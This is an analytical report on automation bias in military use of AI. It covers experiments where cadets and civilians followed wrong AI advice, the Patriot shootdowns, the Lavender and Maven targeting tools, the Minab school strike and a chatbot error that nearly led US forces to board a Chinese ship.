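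The real gap between the cadets and the public may be wider, because wrong advice can only mislead someone whose first answer was right. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right and the public 52%, so the cadets probably began with more right answers, yet they abandoned fewer of them.

The figures for rejecting good advice are harder to accept as evidence of algorithm aversion, which Kahn and colleagues find equally common in both groups and much more common than automation bias. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, 229 cases would mean that cadets rejected good advice almost nine times in ten. A simpler explanation is that the count includes people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change when the adviser agreed with them. In that case, the near-identical percentages are weak evidence about aversion, and the two groups may have behaved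 quite differently.

Aversion is still a danger. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification. The researchers acknowledge that their measure of aversion can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

It's also unclear how specific these results are to machines. Cadets switched at almost the same rate for an AI (6.5%) as for a human analyst (6.1%). But they switched more often when the adviser's testing was described as extensive (8.5% of rounds) than when it was described as unfinished (4.6%). Among the matched civilians, neither the kind of adviser nor the description of its testing made a significant difference.

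### Why cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI made the cadets more discerning, though they say they cannot prove it. About 14% of the cadets answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, compared with 0.3% of the full nine-country sample. They were more enthusiastic than the public about AI's benefits, but also more worried about its dangers and less likely to think it more accurate than people.

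However, the regression gives this explanation little support. Being at West Point predicted fewer errors, but AI background and attitudes to AI did not. Something else about the cadets may explain the difference. West Point selects its students, and the comparison group came from nine countries, not just the United States. The cadets also took the survey three years later, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar to many people. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but people's reaction to the words "AI algorithm" could easily have changed between 2022 and 2025.

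The experiment also differed from work in a headquarters. The cadets had not yet commanded anyone, and each worked alone on a 12-minute survey. They earned a bonus of 0.1% of the course marks for completing it, whether or not their answers were right. A tired targeting officer has more reason to be careful but less opportunity, so the rate in a real headquarters could be higher or lower.

The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people overlook something because no alert appeared, since participants in rounds without advice gave one answer and moved on. These may be the more common errors for an analyst watching hours of drone video. The experiment tested individuals, so it could not show what happens when an army's procedures require staff to trust a tool more than its accuracy warrants.

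### What senior officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are closer to strategic decisions than cadets are. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, to work out which features raise or lower trust.

The officers trusted AI more for strategic decisions when its purpose was non-lethal, when it was precise and when people kept some control over it. International oversight also increased their trust, and they weighed harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission. Lushenko argues that these findings contradict the claim that service members defer to machines uncritically. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reported that service members generally questioned the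 merits of human-machine teaming in a hypothetical war with a near-equal power.

These are opinions about hypothetical systems, and an officer with sensible opinions about AI can still approve a bad recommendation when tired. Lushenko warns that trust in AI may amount to over-reliance, because the system may not perform as people expect. He also notes that people sometimes trust a tool because they have watched others use it, and that leaders set the culture in which their subordinates adopt it. If so, an officer's private scepticism may affect their decisions less than what the rest of the staff are doing.

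### When people ask a chatbot

The AI adviser in the aircraft experiments gave a one-line verdict, but language models also give reasons. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested what happens when the reasons are bad. Their three experiments, with 1,372 people, used puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

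Participants could consult OpenAI's GPT-4o chatbot as much or as little as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short, confident explanation. In the first experiment, 359 people took part in a laboratory, and a third of them had no chatbot.

People with access to a chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Participants without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong, including puzzles on which they did not consult it. Having a chatbot raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, and confidence did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers increased.

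Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with so little scrutiny that it replaces their own reasoning. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the problem. The experiment recorded only people's answers, so it shows that they adopted the wrong answers but not how carefully they considered them.

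The 79.8% also overstates the harm. The chatbot gave the intuitive wrong answer to the puzzle, so many of those who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5%, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm.

The two studies offered advice in different ways, so comparing the Wharton result with the cadets' 8.3% does not show that soldiers are ten times more careful than civilians. The cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and following the advice meant changing their minds. The Wharton participants chose when to ask for help and could ask before they had thought about the puzzle. Those who asked may have been the ones who were stuck. Military software is often more like the Wharton arrangement. In Maven, for example, the yellow box is already on the screen when the analyst looks at the video.

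### Why a more accurate tool can produce more over-reliance

Making a machine more accurate can worsen automation bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with automation that was constantly highly accurate than with automation that varied between high and low accuracy. The comparison is partly about constancy, because users have more reason to check a tool that sometimes performs poorly.

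Checking a very accurate tool takes time and effort and almost never finds an error. People therefore check less, which is reasonable up to a point. But when a rare error does occur, nobody is looking for it, and people may be out of practice at finding it.

More over-reliance does not have to mean more harm. The number of errors that get through is

recommendations × the tool's error rate × the share of its errors that people miss.

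In an invented example, a tool makes 1,000 recommendations, 10% of them are wrong, and alert staff miss a fifth of the errors, so 20 get through. A better tool is wrong only 2% of the time, so even though its complacent users miss four-fifths of the errors, only 16 get through. But if the better tool is also fast enough for the headquarters to handle 5,000 recommendations, 80 errors get through. The tool's record on each recommendation would justify the staff's confidence in it, but the total harm would be four times as high as with the first tool.

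The Wharton results show why relying on a tool can improve performance on average. If people kept using the chatbot in the same way, it would need to be right only about 36% of the time for them to do as well as people without it. Most real tools are right far more often than that on tasks that suit them. But an average gives every puzzle equal weight, and in targeting a single error may matter more than hundreds of correct identifications.

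People can also over-rely on an inaccurate machine. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, and people still followed it. In the first two experiments, nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to discover how unreliable it was. A headquarters may be in a similar position when it can't confirm what a strike hit.

### What time pressure adds

Horowitz and Kahn treat as well established that time pressure increases automation bias, and did not set out to test it. People switched more often in the study's harder rounds, by about 3.5 percentage points after AI advice and 4.1 after human advice. But those rounds combined less time with a more obscured aircraft, and they always came last, so the figures can't isolate the effect of time. It is also rational to defer more when the aircraft is harder to see.

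Shaw and Nave tested time pressure more directly. In their second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Without the chatbot, the limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. It did not clearly make people defer to the chatbot more. People with the limit consulted the chatbot slightly less often, and those who consulted it followed its wrong answers 72.3% of the time, compared with 74.6% without a limit.

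This evidence suggests that time pressure lowers accuracy mainly by weakening people's own reasoning. Among frequent users of the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. Rushed people with a good tool therefore did far better than rushed people without one. This is a strong argument for giving hurried staff an AI, but it also means that the results depend more on the AI when people are least able to correct it.

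A thirty-second limit on a puzzle creates mild pressure, without fear, fatigue or danger, so the experiment can't rule out that people would defer more to the machine in a longer crisis. Time-outs also counted as wrong answers, which makes accuracy under pressure look somewhat worse.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The best-measured remedy is to combine rewards with immediate feedback. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, which had 450 participants, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. When people in this group consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they rejected its answer 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had not become more suspicious of the chatbot in general.

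That is a large improvement, but they still followed the wrong answer in more than half of the cases. They solved 45.5% of the puzzles when a wrong chatbot was available and 64.2% when they had no chatbot. The experiment also doesn't show whether the money or the feedback caused the improvement. An army can give immediate feedback in training, where instructors know the right answer, but in a campaign the truth about a target may take weeks to emerge, if it ever does.

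In the full nine-country sample, describing a tool as having had "extensive testing" raised switching after AI advice by about 1.7 percentage points, and among cadets it nearly doubled the overall switching rate. But in these experiments the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so it encouraged people to accept bad advice as well as good. Such a label helps only if it is true for the conditions in which people are using the tool, and a model with an excellent record in a desert may need a different label in a city.

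On interface design, Kahn and colleagues rely on a 2025 review by G. Romeo and D. Conti, which found that the most effective designs push users to engage critically with the output and verify it independently. Explanations are less dependable, because simplistic or mentally demanding ones can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. The Wharton experiments also suggest this, since every wrong answer in them came with a short explanation. This casts doubt on the idea that an AI is safer if it gives its reasons, because a commander may find a fluent reason more convincing than a bare score.

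The evidence that training helps is weaker than its popularity suggests. Writers on military AI recommend crisis games, courses in AI literacy, and staff whose job is to challenge the machine. West Point cadets, who are taught about AI, did well in the study by Kahn and colleagues, but the study did not compare them with similar cadets who had not been taught. Their general ability could also explain the result. In the first Wharton experiment, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong advice, and people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow it.

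Skill at the task may matter as much as knowledge of AI. In the nine-country survey, people who were better at recognising aircraft were less easily swayed, as one would expect if they could see that the advice was wrong. An eight-hour course on operating Maven would not give an analyst that ability. It comes from practice at reading imagery, which is the work the software is meant to take over.

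The difference between the cadets' experiment and the chatbot experiments suggests also having people record their own answer before they see the machine's. None of these studies directly compared answering first with seeing the machine's answer first. A command could easily make that comparison by hiding the yellow box on a random sample of images until the analyst had made a judgement. This would slow analysts down on those images, but it would show how often they agree with the software only because they saw its answer first.

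## How does a military organisation pass an error on instead of catching it?

An organisation should make fewer mistakes than any one of its members when several people review each decision, provided they have different evidence and enough time to object. When they all read the same record or machine output, if one person misses an error, the others usually miss it too, and each new signature makes the finding look more certain than it is.

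### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave the best-known account of such failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. He rated systems on two scales, complexity and coupling. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways designers did not plan and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, parts affect one another so fast that people have little time to stop a failure.

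Perrow argued that in a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, such as a nuclear plant, small faults will now and then combine into an accident that none of them would have caused alone. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, not because they happen often. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex, but its departments are loosely coupled, so somebody can usually sort out a problem in one before it ruins another.

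Perrow doubted that extra safeguards would solve the problem, since each one adds parts that can interact with the others. He also thought complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of organisation, because complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires fixed procedures that everyone follows immediately.

Other scholars, among them Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, replied that some organisations run dangerous, complex systems with very few accidents. Their examples included US aircraft carriers, where crews train constantly and junior sailors can stop a landing. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it predicts that accidents will happen eventually but not how often.

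Even so, the idea of coupling helps to explain what targeting software changes. When staff moved detections by hand from one system to the next, the work was slow, but it gave several people a reason to open the file. A single platform removes the delay, but it also removes those chances to notice a mistake unless someone deliberately restores them.

### How records go stale and lose their caveats

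If an analyst classifies a building as a barracks, the database lists it as a barracks until someone changes the entry, whatever happens to the building. The main US target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

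Software that merges many feeds can hide outdated information. When a map shows this morning's drone video and the current position of every aircraft, a label that someone typed a decade ago looks current too.

Doubts also disappear as a finding moves up the chain of command. An analyst may write that a compound is "probably" a naval headquarters, based on old images and one intercepted call. The next summary leaves out "probably", and the commander's map shows the compound as a red symbol. If the identification depends on three independent judgements, each 80% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is only about 51%, but the symbol looks the same as it would for a nearly certain identification.

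Military organisations passed errors on long before AI. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now runs a wargaming programme at Stanford, says bad intelligence officers have always left out where their data came from. She made the comment in Keating (2026), *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, about a false AI-assisted report on a Chinese ship's cargo. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of its sources.

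### What four reviewers are worth

Suppose that a headquarters considers 1,000 proposed targets and that 1% of them, or 10, are wrong. Four reviewers check every target, and each catches half of the errors. If they work independently and from different evidence, the number of wrong targets left is

10 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.625.

Now suppose all four read the same machine-written summary. Either all of them can see the flaw or none can, depending on whether the summary reveals it. They amount to a single check, so 10 × 0.5 = 5 wrong targets remain, eight times as many as with four independent checks. The paperwork would look the same in both cases, with four signatures on every target.

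Real headquarters probably fall somewhere in between. For example, the reviewers may be independent, but four of the ten errors may come from old records that nothing in the reviewers' files contradicts. Those four would survive any number of reviewers. Of the other six, an average of about 0.4 would also survive, for a total of about 4.4.

Independent review has a cost, which helps to explain why organisations give it up. Suppose that each reviewer also wrongly rejects 5% of the 990 sound targets, and that any reviewer can veto a target:

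| Arrangement | Wrong targets left | Sound targets rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent reviewers | 0.6 | 184 |
| Four independent reviewers, with four errors that no file reveals | 4.4 | 184 |
| Four reviewers who share one summary | 5 | 50 |

A commander with orders to strike quickly will notice the 184 missing targets straight away, but may not discover the extra four or five wrong ones until after the strike.

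### Tempo and quotas

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the US military added large language models to it, and 5,000 afterwards, according to Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). Manson also describes an Army targeter who was sceptical at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had flagged each target.

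If a headquarters has 50 reviewers who each work 12 hours a day, they can spend a total of 36 minutes on each of 1,000 daily targets, or 9 minutes on each of four independent reviews. At 5,000 targets a day, each review gets less than 2 minutes. The checking then gets worse even if the reviewers are as careful as before, and reading a shared summary becomes the only practical way to finish.

Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, argues that AI has the opposite effect. Its spokesman said in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) that the software screens incoming data first, which lets analysts concentrate on verification. That would be true if commanders kept the number of targets fixed and used the saved time for checking.

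But software companies and governments tend to advertise the larger output. In an interview excerpted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026), Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 Iraq war. He claimed that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many targets in two weeks. This is a vendor's boast, but if it is even roughly right, far fewer people now have a chance to recognise a particular building.

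A quota makes a military organisation more likely to pass an error on, because careful review can look like poor performance. If leaders want a fixed number of targets, a reviewer who rejects one leaves a gap that the staff must fill, probably with a target they had ranked lower because the evidence was weaker.

### Procedures, groupthink and lost skills

Operators sometimes over-rely on software because procedures require them to. Kahn and colleagues, who argue that critics often blame software for human error, make an exception for procedures that tell operators to follow the software's recommendations without critical thinking. Under such procedures, a sceptical operator has to break the rules to prevent a mistake.

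Procedures that tell people to defer to a machine can be sensible. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because manual corrections make a crash more likely, as Perry World House notes. But catapult launches are nearly identical, and the Navy has observed many of them. A rule to trust targeting software rests on much less evidence when the enemy, the city and the data are new.

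The psychologist Irving Janis used the term groupthink for the tendency of close-knit groups to value agreement over an honest look at the alternatives. He developed the idea in 1972 from cases such as the failed US-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, when advisers kept their doubts about the plan to themselves. Later laboratory tests supported only parts of his theory.

An AI recommendation could strengthen groupthink by giving the group an early answer that seems neutral, so that a dissenter has to dispute the recommendation as well as the general's view. It could also weaken groupthink if staff used the software to generate objections to the plan, since software doesn't risk its career by disagreeing. There is little direct evidence of either effect in military staffs. Someone formally assigned to challenge the output adds an independent check only if they have other evidence.

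Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice, and the better evidence on it comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% before the change to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the fall. If image analysts are similar, an army can't assume that its staff will be as good at catching errors after several years with the software as they were when it arrived.

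### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's software followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but crews relied on it to classify what the radar detected.

On 23 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was not working, most likely because of a power failure. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide,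 and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

On 2 April, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery's launchers were on standby and could not fire. When the false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the crew to make the launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

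These cases fit Perrow's theory well. The Tornado would probably have survived with a working signal, narrower criteria or a radio link. The standby setting was a safeguard, but it interacted with the automatic mode in a way the officer did not expect.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that, with about 41,000 coalition flights and 60 Patriot batteries, the radars had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to kill someone. The main facts are well established. The Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control.

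### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli military's Lavender tool had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. The officers said the army approved wide use of its lists after checking a sample and finding them about 90% accurate. They said staff then often acted as a "rubber stamp", sometimes confirming little more than that the target was a man. One officer described constant pressure to supply more targets.

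The army denied most of this. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under its rules and international law.

Based on later reporting by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post*, Kahn and colleagues think the early account, in which operators made more errors because they had only seconds to decide, was probably wrong. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted in Israel's rules of engagement.

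Both sides therefore accept that a data tool helped to identify targets, but they dispute what its output meant and how carefully people checked it. Outsiders can't settle either point without the army's records.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, automation bias describes the case poorly. An officer who approved names from a list that his superiors considered accurate enough was carrying out policy. If the reported 10% error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 would have been on the list by mistake, and the commanders who accepted the rate would have known roughly how many to expect. Better training for the officers approving names would not have changed that number much.

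But both explanations may be partly true. Once a headquarters has declared an error rate acceptable, its staff have less reason to examine individual names, and they can infer little from one sample's error rate about how the tool performs later on different people.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Counts vary, and The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. A preliminary Pentagon review in March found that the United States was responsible.

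The fullest account of the causes is a Bloomberg investigation based on anonymous officials, some of whom were directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Many outlets have repeated it, but this adds no independent confirmation. The officials described these failures:

- The main target database still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. It had once been part of a military compound, but builders had walled the school off by 2017.
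- An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system with no connection to the main database.
- The Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reduced much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes.
- Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why.
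- Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of the units that work to prevent civilian harm, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from the team reviewed the site. Such a review was routine but not compulsory.

The school had a website and appeared on online maps, so contrary evidence was available outside the military's files. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite images that did not show the school. The age of the images may not fully explain the error, because a commercial image from 2018 already showed painted walls and a football pitch.

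It is also unclear whether anyone checked the old record before the strike. The Decoder reports that US doctrine includes an optional step, target vetting, to verify the intelligence behind a target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the campaign, but nobody has publicly established whether it vetted them.

The claim that Maven nominated the school remains unproven. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) cites a former senior defence official who told the *Washington Post* not to assume it, because the site had probably been on US target lists for years. According to Bloomberg, the site entered Maven with its old classification, along with other potential targets, and later emerged as one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven may therefore have helped move the school up the list without having put it there. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led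 to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express, 2026) also concludes that the reporting does not show that an AI system independently decided to attack.

In July, Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), citing CNN, stated that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. Press TV is Iranian state media and has an obvious interest in the claim. If the claim is true, the organisation produced a warning and its leaders overrode it, which is a different failure from losing a note in an unconnected system.

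The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that in September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, in Minab and in a second strike the same day. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted the finding.

The Pentagon had still not published its own report by mid-October 2026. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials had described it as nearly complete for months, but that top Pentagon officials intended to hold it back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, but that may not help much while the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is continuing.

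### What has changed in Maven

Since the strike on a school in Iran, Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these functions had already caught some anomalies. Centcom has also made dozens of adjustments to Maven and added open-source data on where civilians are, according to *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, an article in the Russian outlet 72news.ru that relays Bloomberg's reporting. The article adds that some defence officials and experts privately think a repeat is still quite likely.

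The value of these changes depends on what the software compares. If it only rereads the target record, it becomes a fifth reviewer relying on the same summary as the other four. Public maps and recent commercial images would provide independent evidence, and at Minab they would have contradicted the record.

The new functions could also encourage the mistake that Centcom staff reportedly made before the strike, when they wrongly expected Maven to flag old intelligence. Now that Maven sometimes does flag it, staff have more reason to treat the absence of a warning as proof that a target is sound.

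### Did AI cause these failures?

A sceptic could say Minab was an ordinary intelligence failure that happened to involve new software. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In O'Connor (2026), *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, former officials say that AI-supported systems in the war largely worked as programmed, and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

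In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, told Congress that officers had used a flawed method to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, that the databases for checking targets did not have the embassy's correct location, and that no review had caught either mistake. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident. If Tenet's account is right, the case supports the sceptic, because the reviewers failed in the way the shared-summary calculation predicts even though no AI was involved.

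At Minab, too, most of the reported causes were human choices. People cut the civilian-harm team and failed to connect the databases, and political leaders wanted a thousand targets in a day. Even if officers had compiled the target list by hand, the old record might well have put the school on it.

AI probably made two of the reported failures worse. It allowed a small staff to prepare a very large attack quickly, which left less time and fewer people to question each site. It also gave some of those people a reason to think the sites had already been checked. Neither point proves that the school would have survived without Maven, but both link Maven to the failures by more than timing.

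The evidence that the software saves lives overall by making targeting more accurate, even with these errors, is poor. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars into early use of military AI in Somalia, found that civilian harm rose and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The rise alone doesn't show that AI caused it, because the Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

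Minab can also support the case for more AI. Some targeting experts want software to compare target records automatically with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person. The technology available in February 2026 could easily have done this, and the check might have saved the school. The US military had used AI mainly to prepare targets faster and left people to check the old records.

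## Has reliance on AI caused strategic surprise?

According to anonymous sources, US forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship in the spring of 2026 because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. If the sources are right, this is the clearest public case of an AI error almost causing a strategic surprise. Israel's failure to foresee the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 is a weaker case. Israeli forces relied too much on sensors, but the official inquiries put more of the blame on what senior officers believed about Hamas.

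### Missed attacks and unforeseen consequences

A state can suffer strategic surprise in two ways. An enemy may attack when the state's leaders don't expect it, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor in 1941. Or the state's own action may have consequences its leaders didn't foresee, such as a fight with China over a ship with a harmless cargo.

Relying on software can lead to errors of omission, which can hide a coming attack, and errors of commission, which can set off a harmful action. A commander who sets the alarms to respond to fainter signs will miss fewer attacks, but will also tend to get more false reports and send out more aircraft and boarding parties for nothing.

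### The Chinese ship

On 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military during the war with Iran. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo manifest. The information came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapon components. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

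Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Armed troops prepared to board, and military aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, found the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage.

The official format may have done as much damage as the original mistake. Readers tend to assume that someone has weighed the sources behind an official report, because writing one used to require that work. Software can now put any claim into that format in seconds. According to The Maritime Executive, officials discovered only on closer reading that AI had supplied the contents, which suggests that the analyst had not clearly labelled them.

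Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits the analyst, who accepted the chatbot's answer, better than the commanders, who may not have known a machine was involved. They trusted what looked like a colleague's work, and a course on the weaknesses of chatbots would not have helped them see that this report needed extra checking.

### What nobody outside the military knows

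The whole account depends on four unnamed people. According to Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian report on the CNN story, all four described the planned operation, but only two said that armed troops were preparing to board, and only two said that aircraft were in the air. Dozens of retellings leave out this distinction.

CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, which is a large gap because many industrial goods have both civilian and nuclear uses. The chatbot may have invented a connection to nuclear weapons, an error usually called a "hallucination". Or it may have mistaken an ordinary pump or metal part for a more specialised one, as a human analyst might.

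CNN also could not determine whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one. The difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official who said the internal tools are "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* reports that the ship's name and the exact date of the incident are not public, and AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* reports that CNN did not specify the ship's destination.

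Accounts differ on how officials caught the error. The Indian Express credits "more experienced analysts", and Perfil says officials returned to the original data, but Keating says CNN's story does not make clear how they found it. If a routine check caught the mistake, the system worked, although very late, but the next false report might get through if the discovery depended on one officer happening to be curious.

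One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war". Nobody can verify that claim either, because its truth depends on how the ship's crew and the Chinese government would have reacted.

### The official response

The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN's questions, and US Central Command did not immediately respond to AFP. Within days, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for investigations by the inspectors general of the agencies involved. They wanted the inspectors general to have unrestricted access to records of this incident, the Minab strike and any similar failures the government had not disclosed.

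Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* points out that the senators released nothing that independently established the failures. Their letter relied on press reports. The letter also said that Special Operations Command Pacific circulated the false intelligence, whereas most accounts of CNN's story say only that the underlying information came from that command. It is therefore unclear which headquarters issued the report. By late October 2026, neither inspector general appeared to have opened an inquiry.

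The Pentagon office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI was also short of staff. It had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress. Oliverio (2026) reports the audit in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The audit describes staffing shortly before the ship incident, though it was not a response to it.

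Officials told CNN that no single set of rules governs how staff must verify AI-generated information before using it in operations. One source said similar errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. If that is true, the ship incident became public because it went unusually far, and the number of smaller errors is unknown.

Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, reported Chinese analysts' reactions in the state-run Global Times. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned against putting speed ahead of verification. The 2024 declaration by China and the United States that AI should not have authority to launch nuclear weapons would not have helped, because people made every decision in this incident.

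### How much a warning is worth

Even a very accurate tool produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that 1 ship in 1,000 carries illicit cargo. A tool flags 99% of the ships that carry it, and wrongly flags 1% of the ships that don't. Among 100,000 ships, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit cargo | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Legal cargo | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
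| All ships | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

The tool flags 1,098 ships, and only 99 of them carry illicit cargo. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same result:

P(illicit | flag) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09.

A flag is therefore right about 9% of the time. The "99% accurate" figure is the chance that the tool flags a guilty ship, but someone could easily mistake it for the chance that a flagged ship is guilty. People who make this mistake are neglecting the base rate, which here is 1 guilty ship in 1,000.

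The flag raises the probability of a real shipment from 0.1% to 9%, which easily justifies another look at the manifest. It would justify boarding only if stopping one real shipment were worth the harm of boarding about ten innocent ships.

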